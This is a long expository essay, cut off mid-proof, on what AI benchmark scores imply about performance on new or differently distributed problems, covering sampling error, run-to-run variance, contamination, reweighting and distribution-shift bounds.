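# How far benchmark accuracy generalises to problems with unseen properties

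## What a benchmark score is and what is inferred from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The result is usually the percentage of problems that a system solves, which developers publish when they release a new model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, observe that people often treat these percentages as summaries of abilities such as reasoning, and that the summaries influence decisions about which models to adopt and what to research next. Few of the people making those decisions care about the benchmark's own problems. They want to know how a system will do on their problems, which may be longer, harder, differently worded or from another field. How well the percentage predicts this depends on what the two sets of problems have in common, and on facts about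 the system that the percentage doesn't capture.

### Items, properties and distributions

GSM8K is a well-known benchmark of school mathematics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, divides it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering grade-school word problems) and a metric (the answer must match the stored one exactly). The benchmark's makers want to learn about the phenomenon, but what they run is the task and the metric. An *item* is one problem together with its marking rule, and *accuracy* is the share of items that a system solves.

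The system that a benchmark scores is a language model together with its harness, the software that determines which tools the model can use and what it retains from one step to the next. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Many models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so accuracy is strictly the expected share of correct answers, meaning the average over repeated attempts.

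From here on, we use a toy benchmark because it is easier to think about than GSM8K. It has 300 addition problems, 100 each with two-digit, three-digit and four-digit numbers. The number of digits is a *problem property*, a feature of a problem that one can state without knowing who solves it. Topic and wording are problem properties too. "Being a sum that this model gets wrong" is not, because identifying those sums requires running the model.

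A *problem distribution* gives the probability of drawing each possible problem. For the additions, we could choose a length of two, three or four digits with equal chance, then choose two numbers of that length at random. Repeating this, with each draw independent of the earlier ones, produces an *i.i.d. sample* (short for "independent and identically distributed"). The toy benchmark has exactly 100 problems of each length, which makes it slightly more even than chance would, but this does no harm.

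The test's designer chose the equal thirds. There are about 81.8 million ways to pair two numbers of the same length between two and four digits, and 99% of them are four-digit pairs. Drawing evenly from all the pairs would therefore produce a test with the same kinds of sum in very different proportions. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. An agent that has to find its way to a reward succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The testers then add 1,000 trials in which the reward sits directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of those, its success rate rises to about 95%, even though it is no better at finding its way.

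The *support* of a distribution is the set of problems to which it gives some probability. The toy benchmark's support includes four-digit sums but not six-digit sums. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution that the testers used and the one that a conclusion is about. If nearly all of a shop's sums have four digits, the shift is within the support, because the problems are the same and only their proportions differ. If an accounts office adds six-digit numbers, the shift goes outside the support, and drawing more items from the benchmark's distribution would never produce one of the office's sums.

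### Three claims of growing strength

Suppose a system scores 90%. People attach at least three claims to that number:

1. The system solves 90% of these items.
2. It would solve about 90% of new items drawn in the same way.
3. It would do well on problems with other properties.

The claim about the benchmark's own items needs little beyond correct marking and enough repeated runs, but the claim about new items covers a population that nobody has tested in full. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed items *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the wider population of similar questions *generalised accuracy*. Two models can differ reliably on the fixed items without differing reliably on the population, because the chance selection of items adds uncertainty.

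Inferring from a benchmark score how a model would do on new items drawn in the same way also assumes that the benchmark's items are roughly a random sample, and mostly they are not. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling, including 7.0% that used it alone, and 12.3% used whatever dataset was available. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the usual practice as purposive, meaning that designers pick items that span a range of difficulty and have clear answers that can be verified. For such a benchmark, "new items drawn in the same way" has no exact meaning, and the closest equivalent would be more items written by the same people.

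A correct score can also mislead about performance on new problems because of *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Suppose that 100 of the 300 additions are in the training data with their answers, and that the system recalls all of them and works out 85% of the other 200. It then solves 270 of the 300. Its score of 90% is correct, but it will solve only 85% of new additions. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had released no information about the training data of its most advanced models. One remedy is to hide the test data from developers, as NIST does in an evaluation programme it began in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

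Keeping a benchmark's items hidden protects the claim that a model will do as well on new items of the same kind. Neither hiding the items nor adding more of them supports the claim that it will do as well on problems with other properties, because the items often all share a property that nobody meant to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that language-model developers often use as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even solving every AIME problem ever set would therefore not show how well a model solves the same problems with large numbers.

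*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. At best, if the sample is representative, that score converges on the share of problems the model would solve across further i.i.d. samples. Voudouris and colleagues regard a capability as a disposition, meaning what the system would do as the demands of the problems change, and they write that the score "tells us nothing" about this. That is fair for the score alone. Someone who also knows how the model's successes vary with problem length, or how it arrives at its answers, may have good reason to expect it to cope with other kinds of problems, but that reason comes from the additional knowledge.

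### From a score to a general ability

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how quickly people can move from a score to a claim about other problems. One of its headline results came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Even Astra's accuracy on the benchmark's own items therefore depends on which harness is used.

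Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era", AGI being artificial general intelligence, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, wrote that OpenAI based its declaration on the 99.9% score. That may be too simple, because AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold, and Brockman presumably had more evidence than one benchmark. Anyone who rests the claim on the score must infer first from the games in the test set to unfamiliar games in general, and then from games to everything else that "general" covers. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a comment that OpenAI printed in its announcement, made only the first, smaller inference when he described a "meaningful step change"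 in solving novel environments. Constantin reports that the benchmark's creators do not claim AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 supports the larger claim better than most benchmarks would. Its designers built it from unfamiliar problems, so a high score is some evidence that a model can cope with novelty, unlike a high score on school arithmetic. But it tests only one kind of novelty. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of such claims, found the result impressive and said in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key question was how robust the ability behind it is.

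Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, 서 (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that the two models tied at 61 points on the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would infer a large improvement that the index does not show. Some commentators concluded that the index did not reflect real progress, and they may be right. The scores do not conflict, however, because each summarises performance on a different collection of problems, and a model can improve greatly on one collection and hardly at all on another.

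People often take a benchmark score as a measure of an ability because the benchmark is named after it. In 2024 the journal *Nature* reported in a headline that AI now beat humans at basic tasks. The evidence was a set of benchmarks with labels such as "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". Mitchell accepted the scores but objected to the labels, which describe what the makers of a dataset hope it tests. Beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability itself. This objection holds even if the systems of 2024 were good readers, because it concerns what the headline writers could conclude from their evidence.

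### Two systems with the same score

Now give the 300 additions to two systems, A and B.

| Digits in each number | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 90% |
| Three | 98% | 90% |
| Four | 72% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Six | not tested | not tested |

A and B each solve 270 items, so they tie on a leaderboard. A user whose sums all have four digits should prefer B, which leads by 18 points on those. A user whose sums are half two-digit and half three-digit should prefer A, which gets 99% of them right and leads by 9 points. Users can work out which is better for them from the rows of the table, weighted by their own mix of the three lengths, but not from the average.

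The average limits how low accuracy can be within the support. With equal thirds, a system that scores 90% overall must score at least 70% on each third, because even with 100% on the other two, it needs 70% on the remaining one to average 90%. A's 72% on four-digit sums is close to the lowest its overall score allows. But the table is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100% on six-digit sums, for both A and B.

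B may well be ahead of A at six digits, since A's accuracy falls as the sums get longer and B's stays flat, but that prediction rests on an assumption about how the two systems work. If B contains a sound procedure for addition but makes an output error in one answer in ten, it would also score 90% on six-digit sums. If B instead contains only a stored table of the 81.8 million sums in the support, with a tenth of the entries wrong at every length, it would score zero on six-digit sums. Both versions of B would be expected to produce the same scores on two, three and four digits, and no further test at those lengths would tell them apart.

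Burnell and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that differ in much the same way. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. Their success rates over many trips are similar, but the average doesn't show that the first car's owner can look out of the window and decide whether to take it. System A is like the first car. System B is like the second, because the number of digits doesn't help predict when it will make an error.

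Real results also contain such differences. NIST looked at two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both tasks. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table problems than on the logic problems, and less between attempts at the same question. A user deciding in advance which questions to give a model could therefore better predict its success on the table problems, provided that some property of the questions identified the hard ones.

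Evidence about problems with other properties must therefore come from sources other than the score. Statistical theory and philosophical analysis can establish what follows from which assumptions. Four kinds of empirical study record what systems do when the problems change: retests on new problems, experiments that change one property at a time, comparisons across many benchmarks, and attempts to predict success on unseen tasks. Trials and observations of AI in real work come closest to what most users want to know, but researchers usually have the least control there over which properties change.

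## Sampling theory: what a random sample of problems guarantees

Sampling theory supports one of the claims people base on a benchmark score, which is that the system would solve about the same share of new items drawn in the same way. The proof requires that the benchmark items are a random sample and that nobody has fitted the system to them, but it doesn't depend on how the system works.

### Why the score converges

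Suppose a system has a fixed chance of solving each possible sum in the toy benchmark's distribution. The chance could be 100% for some sums and zero for others, in any pattern. If one sum is drawn at random and the system tries it once, its chance of success is the average of its chances on all the possible sums, each weighted by the probability of drawing it. This average, usually written μ, is the system's generalised accuracy.

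Each draw has the same chance μ of success, so independent draws behave like tosses of one biased coin, even if some problems are easy and others far too hard. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the score is the average of *n* draws, with expected value μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/*n*. The variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the score converges on μ, a result known as the law of large numbers.

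This argument does not depend on how the system works internally, so the guarantee is very general. But for the same reason, system B's score converges on 90% whether the system contains a sound procedure for addition or a faulty stored table.

For the argument to hold, developers can use the items only in certain ways. Contamination can make the system more likely to solve these items than newly drawn ones. A developer who tests many versions on the same items and reports the best score will usually overstate that version's accuracy, because the best-scoring version tends to have been lucky. If an agent carries notes from one item to the next, its attempts are no longer independent.

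### How far off the score can be

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a score and μ. It equals √(μ(1 − μ)/*n*), with the observed score standing in for the unknown μ. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 items, so a system that scores 80% on it has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points. In large samples, scores roughly follow a normal distribution around μ, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. This gives a margin of about 5.6 points either way, or an interval from 74.4% to 85.6%. If many testers each drew their own 198 questions and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain μ.

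Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives a margin without the normal approximation. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the average misses μ by *t* or more is at most 2exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this to 5% and solving for *t* gives √(ln 40/(2*n*)), which is 9.7 points for 198 items. Part of the extra width comes from ignoring the observed score, since the normal margin at 50% accuracy would be 7.0 points. The rest arises because the bound holds for every sample size and every distribution of scores. For the margins of 22 systems to hold all at once with 95% probability, Hoeffding's margin widens to 13.1 points. This wider margin also holds when a developer picks the best of 22 versions.

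Both margins shrink with the square root of *n*, so halving them takes four times as many items. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within one point takes roughly 6,150 items by the normal approximation and 18,400 by Hoeffding's bound. Neither formula depends on the size of the population, so the toy benchmark's 300 additions are enough to estimate average accuracy over 81.8 million possible sums. At an accuracy of 90%, the normal approximation gives a margin of 3.4 points.

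The normal approximation is unreliable on small benchmarks. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If a model solves all 20 items of a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the true accuracy is certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. With 198 items and 80% accuracy, the choice hardly matters, because the Wilson interval is about 74% to 85% and the normal one is about 74% to 86%.

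### Fixed items and the wider population

These margins are for generalised accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's distinction between generalised and benchmark accuracy, shows that the two need different calculations. This is because a score varies for two reasons, and only one of them affects accuracy on the fixed items.

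Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the split. Treat the benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and let the system attempt each of the *n* questions *K* times. Then:

variance of the score = (between-item variance)/*n* + (within-item variance)/(*nK*)

A system's chance of success varies from one question to another (between-item variance), and its results vary between attempts at the same question (within-item variance). Benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, so only within-item variance adds uncertainty, and enough repeated attempts will make it negligible. Both kinds of variance add uncertainty to generalised accuracy, so its interval is wider. Testers can reduce the between-item part only by adding questions.

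Two extreme systems, both scoring 80% on 198 questions, show the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. One always solves the same four fifths of the questions and fails the rest, so a single run gives its benchmark accuracy exactly, but repeat runs don't reduce the margin of 5.6 points either way on its generalised accuracy. The other has an 80% chance of solving any question, so the choice of questions doesn't affect its expected score, and ten runs narrow the margin for both kinds of accuracy from 5.6 points to 1.8. Real systems fall in between. Miller works out a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, making four attempts per question instead of one halves the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it.

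Many evaluators use the same formula for benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. NIST reports that this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is sometimes the right target. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of important open problems such as P versus NP, where the goal is to solve those particular problems.

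A comparison between two systems can be much more precise than either system's own score if both answer the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if their results are treated as separate samples. Pairing the results question by question and averaging over repeated answers typically reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Even so, *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models in one public comparison were not statistically significant.

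### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also used *generalised linear mixed models* (GLMMs) to analyse the answers of 22 frontier language models to questions from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. The simplest GLMM gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty. The ability minus the difficulty equals the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses much the same equation. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. Generalised accuracy is the system's average chance of success over the whole distribution, including difficulties that no question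 in the test has.

On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the plain averages, and its intervals were the narrowest of the methods compared. The extra precision depends on assumptions that a plain average of randomly drawn items doesn't need. The difficulties must roughly follow the assumed distribution, and a single ability must describe each system reasonably well. The single-ability assumption fails if one system is strong in physics and weak in chemistry while another is the reverse, though more elaborate GLMMs can relax it by adding parameters. The analyst can check some of these assumptions against the answers.

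The statistical model also produces estimates that a plain average can't, such as how hard each question is. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels hardly predicted which questions were hard for the models. The median estimated difficulty was about the same for questions labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level. The labels would therefore have been little help in forecasting these models' success on harder problems. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

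The variance split also shows where repeated attempts are worthwhile. On the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks with equal averages, extra runs would make the score more precise for the logic problems than for the table problems, while extra questions would help the table problems more.

### Variation between runs

Within-item variance is large for agents, which may take dozens of steps on one task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They used two harnesses and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose the most probable word, but scores still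 varied because computational details such as rounding and batching differ between runs.

One of their agents averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks were a random sample, the formula would give a single run at that score a total standard error of 2.1 points. Since variances add, the choice of tasks would contribute about 1.5 points, as much as the variation between runs. The agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so the 34.4% average includes many tasks that it solves only sometimes.

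*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, as the square-root rule predicts. But those runs would establish the gain only for the 500 tasks. To show that it holds for similar tasks in general, a developer would still have to account for the choice of tasks.

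The scores of models that reason at length before answering also vary between runs. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 12 such models 30 times each on six benchmarks. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of the paired runs. A comparison based on one run of each model would therefore fail to put o4-mini ahead about one time in eight. Across the models, *ReasonBENCH* attributes only 0.6% of the variance to differences between whole runs. Individual answers can still change from run to run, since changes that occur independently on separate items would hardly show up as a difference between whole runs. Such changes probably make up much of the 27% of the variance that the analysis left unexplained.

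In *ComponentBench* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer interfaces, GPT-5 mini worked from screen images and passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. The result changed between runs on 17.3% of the tasks, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The average was therefore a better guide to how many tasks the agent would pass than to which ones.

### Whether the items are a random sample

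All these formulas require random sampling, which only a small minority of benchmarks use. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences, so their review leaves out those that companies released without peer review. Of the 445, 55.2% included items chosen to target particular parts of the task space, and 46.2% included items selected by a filtering rule. The review's results list 12.3% that relied solely on readily available data and another 27.0% that did so in part, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total, so the overall share is either 27% or about 39%.

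The guarantee can still hold when a benchmark's designer selects problems deliberately. The toy benchmark fixes the number of sums of each length and draws at random within each length. For system A this reduces the 95% margin from 3.4 points to 3.1, because the mix of lengths can no longer vary by chance. The calculation works because the designer knows each length's share of the population and draws at random within it. When a dataset is chosen because it was available, nobody knows which kinds of problem it over-represents. A confidence interval doesn't account for the resulting bias, and collecting more items from the same source narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

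Items can also be dependent because they share a source. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large as the simple formula gives, so the 9,622 questions estimate the average about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would.

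Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which turns templates of school mathematics problems into many variants. One small mathematics model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true average only about half the time.

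How much this matters depends on how alike the items from one source are. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the project accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical agent's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. A common correction resamples whole sources instead of single items, but it is useless for a test built from one source, which contains no information about how sources differ. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single project, the corrected intervals never contained the true score. Widening the ordinary intervals with an estimate from earlier agents' results brought coverage back to about 95%.

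### One phrasing per question

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, find a similar dependence in the wording of questions. They divide writing an item into choosing a question and choosing one of the many natural ways to phrase it. Benchmark designers usually write only one phrasing of each question, and the same few people write all of them. If a model performs poorly with their style, it will score lower than it should on many items.

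Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight language tasks, rephrasing each question 20 ways and collecting repeated answers. Accuracy on the original wording differed from average accuracy across the rephrasings by up to 15 points, in a direction that depended on the model. On a rhyming task, the original wording disadvantaged one Llama model and favoured a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about causal judgement, smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored above larger ones with the original wording but below them with the rephrasings. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences reached about 8 points on one task and were somewhat larger on GPQA. All of these models are old as of late 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

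Whether a single style of phrasing breaks independence depends on which population the conclusion is about. If it is about questions as the benchmark's authors would write them, the items can still be independent draws, and the guarantee holds for that population. If it is about questions as users write them, the authors' style can bias every item in the same direction, and adding more items by the same authors won't average the bias away. Rephrasing the items helps to the extent that the new versions resemble what users write, but testers seldom know how close that resemblance is.

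Jo and Wilson argue more broadly that treating a score as a measure of capability requires a theory of what capability is. Plain averaging matches classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random error. Item response theory estimates ability from the pattern of answers. Some versions give more weight to questions that separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Another family of theories treats capability as mastery of separate skills, each needed for certain questions. Applying different theories to the same answers can lead to different conclusions. In one skill-based analysis, poor results on a film-recommendation task led to a low estimate of social reasoning, while a second analysis, which allowed for missing world knowledge, gave a markedly higher one. The law of large numbers can't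 show which analysis is right, because it concerns only the average.

### What the average leaves open

Even for a perfect random sample, the guarantee covers only average accuracy over the distribution, not accuracy on each kind of problem. Suppose 1% of the additions involve some unusual pattern of carrying. A sample of 300 would contain about three of them, and about one sample in twenty would contain none. A system that failed every such sum would lose at most one point of accuracy, well inside the margin of 3.4 points. A user who cares about one kind of problem needs enough items of that kind. System A's 72% on the toy benchmark's 100 four-digit sums has a margin of about 9 points either way.

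The test contains no six-digit sums, and drawing more sums from the same distribution would not add any. Sampling theory puts no limits on a system's accuracy on six-digit sums, because the proof does not connect the system's chance of solving one problem with its chance of solving another.

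## Distribution shift theory: what can be inferred about other problems

Predicting accuracy on a new problem distribution requires an assumption about how a system's success on one problem relates to its success on another. The simplest assumption is that accuracy on a given type of problem, such as four-digit sums, is the same in every distribution. This is enough if only the mix of problem types changes.

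### Reweighting to a new mix

Suppose that 10% of an office's additions have two digits, 20% have three and 70% have four. On the toy benchmark, system A solved 100%, 98% and 72% of the sums of these lengths, and system B solved 90% of each. A's accuracy at the office is then the average of its three success rates, weighted by the office's mix:

0.1 × 100% + 0.2 × 98% + 0.7 × 72% = 80%

B stays at 90%. The two systems tie on the benchmark, but B leads by 10 points at the office, and we can work this out without running another test.

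*Importance weighting* does the same calculation item by item. Each item's weight is the probability of drawing it in the target distribution, *q*(*x*), divided by the probability of drawing it in the benchmark's distribution, *p*(*x*). At the office, two-digit sums have a weight of 0.3, three-digit sums 0.6 and four-digit sums 2.1. If *s*(*x*) is the system's chance of solving problem *x*, the weighted score has the right expected value because the benchmark's probabilities cancel:

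Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · *s*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · *s*(*x*)

The weights depend only on the problems. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), which uses this method to compare language models, notes that a sample of target prompts is enough to estimate them. The office could therefore log a few thousand of its sums, measure their lengths and reweight the benchmark's item-by-item results without checking the answers to those sums.

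*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which reweighting benchmark results can estimate accuracy on a target set of problems. First, the benchmark must be able to include every problem that can occur in the target, because a problem it could never include can't be given a weight. Second, each problem must have the same correct answer in both places or, if the answer is uncertain, the same probability of each possible answer. Statisticians call a shift that meets these conditions *covariate shift*.

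Sums have the same answers everywhere, but other tasks can break the second condition. Suppose a program diagnoses flu from symptoms, and more of a clinic's patients now have coughs. If the clinic has attracted more people with coughs, a cough is as likely to mean flu as it was before. If flu is spreading, a cough is more likely to mean flu. The patients' symptoms could be identical in the two cases while the program's accuracy differs. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift without either correct answers from the target or an assumption about the classifier.

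### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise because some items count for more than others. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) relates this loss of precision to the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence equals the average squared weight over the benchmark's distribution, minus 1. A large weighted sample of *n* items gives an estimate roughly as precise as *n*/(1 + χ²) items drawn directly from the target.

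For the office, the average squared weight is (0.3² + 0.6² + 2.1²)/3 = 1.62, so the divergence is 0.62 and the 300 items are worth about 185. The margin on B's 90% widens from 3.4 points to 4.3. For a user whose sums all have four digits, the weights are 0, 0 and 3, and the divergence is 2. A benchmark of 900 items is then worth 300, because only 300 of its items have four digits.

Reweighting in the opposite direction can require far more items. Suppose the testers had drawn their sums evenly from all 81.8 million pairs, and a user wanted the accuracy for equal thirds. Only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two-digit numbers, so each two-digit item would need a weight of 3,367. The average squared weight would be about 1,134, and the testers would need about 340,000 items to match 300 drawn from the user's mix.

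The average squared weight multiplies across independent properties. If the test and the target differed in ten such properties, each by as much as the office's lengths differ from the benchmark's, it would be 1.62¹⁰, or about 124. A benchmark of 900 items would then be about as informative as seven items drawn from the target. Agapiou and colleagues show that this exponential growth is typical when every dimension matters equally. In many applications the later dimensions matter less and less, and the average squared weight stays moderate. A tester can also reduce it by leaving out properties that don't affect success, if it is clear which those are.

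### Properties that nobody recorded

Weighting by length assumes that the office's four-digit sums are as hard for the system as the benchmark's. Suppose A solves 90% of four-digit sums with few carries and 54% of those with many, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each, which gives the observed 72%. If all the office's four-digit sums have many carries, A will solve 54% of them. The weights can't correct for this unless somebody recorded the number of carries.

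Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, found this kind of error in a real comparison. They used results for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on the MATH competition problems to estimate its performance on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered versions. One part of MATH-Perturb changes surface details such as the numbers, while a harder part changes the logic of the problem. The estimates combined importance weights with a second model that predicted performance from features of the text. They were too optimistic for both parts, and by a larger margin for the harder part.

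The features came from word lists, older language models and GPT-4.1 itself. With most of these feature sets, the harder problems seemed to overlap almost perfectly with MATH, and the average squared weight was close to 1, its lowest possible value. A low value can mean either that two distributions are close or that the recorded features miss the difference between them. Contamination may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training but not MATH-Perturb, and no one can tell from a problem's text whether it was in the training data.

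One remedy is to add a margin to the estimate for the effect the missing properties could have. The margin depends on how much these properties would help to predict success, how much they would help to tell the two distributions apart, and how far the two effects coincide. Benchmark results alone are not enough to measure any of these. An analyst can leave out a recorded property and use the change in the estimate as a guide. But the unrecorded properties may matter more than the recorded one did, and the method still requires the two distributions to overlap.

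### When only the average is known

Developers often publish a single score with no breakdown by length. The office can still calculate limits on a system's accuracy there if it knows the mix of lengths in both the benchmark and its own work, and if sums of the same length are alike in both. A system that scored 90% failed on 10% of the benchmark. At worst, all the failures were on four-digit sums, which have a weight of 2.1, so the failure rate at the office is 21%. At best, they were all on two-digit sums, which have a weight of 0.3, so the rate is 3%. Accuracy at the office is therefore between 79% and 97%, and A's 80% is close to the minimum.

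The same reasoning gave the minimum of 70% on each third of the toy benchmark. In general, if one kind of problem makes up a share α of the benchmark's distribution, the failure rate on it is at most the overall failure rate divided by α. If average accuracy is 90%, accuracy must therefore be at least 50% on any kind that makes up a fifth of the problems, but it could be zero on a kind that makes up a tenth or less.

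When more detailed results are available, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to estimate the lowest average performance over all groups of at least a chosen size. The method ranks problems by the success expected from their recorded properties, then averages over the worst part. For system A, the worst half of the benchmark is all the four-digit sums and half of the three-digit ones, and A solves about 81% of it.

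The tester has to choose which properties can define a group, but doesn't have to guess in advance which group the model will do badly on. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied widely across combinations of age and race, in a way that neither property showed alone.

### Problems outside the support

Suppose that 30% of another office's sums are longer than four digits, and that a system solves 90% of the rest. These shorter sums contribute 0.7 × 90%, or 63 points, to its overall accuracy. The longer sums can contribute from 0 to 30 points, so its overall accuracy lies between 63% and 93%.

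A more general bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of problems. A system's accuracy on the two distributions can't differ by more than this distance, because its chance of success on any problem is between 0 and 1. If the shorter sums occur in the same relative proportions at the office as in the benchmark, the distance is 0.3, since long sums make up 30% of the office's problems and none of the benchmark's. A score of 90% on the benchmark then implies an accuracy of at least 60% at the office. The direct calculation gives a slightly better limit of 63% because it also uses the matching proportions of the shorter sums. If two distributions have no problems in common, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy.

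Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from a bound of this kind and object to it on two grounds. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. The bound is also too pessimistic, because it considers every possible set of problems, including sets on which no realistic classifier would make all its errors. Their *domain adaptation bound* therefore considers only a class of classifiers, such as all those that a certain training method could produce. It applies to yes-or-no questions, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

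target error ≤ benchmark error + ½*d* + λ

The divergence *d* measures how much the probability that two classifiers in the class disagree can differ between the two distributions. One can estimate it from problems without answers by training a classifier to tell benchmark problems from target problems. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller *d* is. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of benchmark error and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

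The proof compares the system with this best joint classifier:

1. The system's target error is at most the best classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target problems.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher than the rate on benchmark problems.
3. On benchmark problems, the two disagree no more often than the sum of their errors there.

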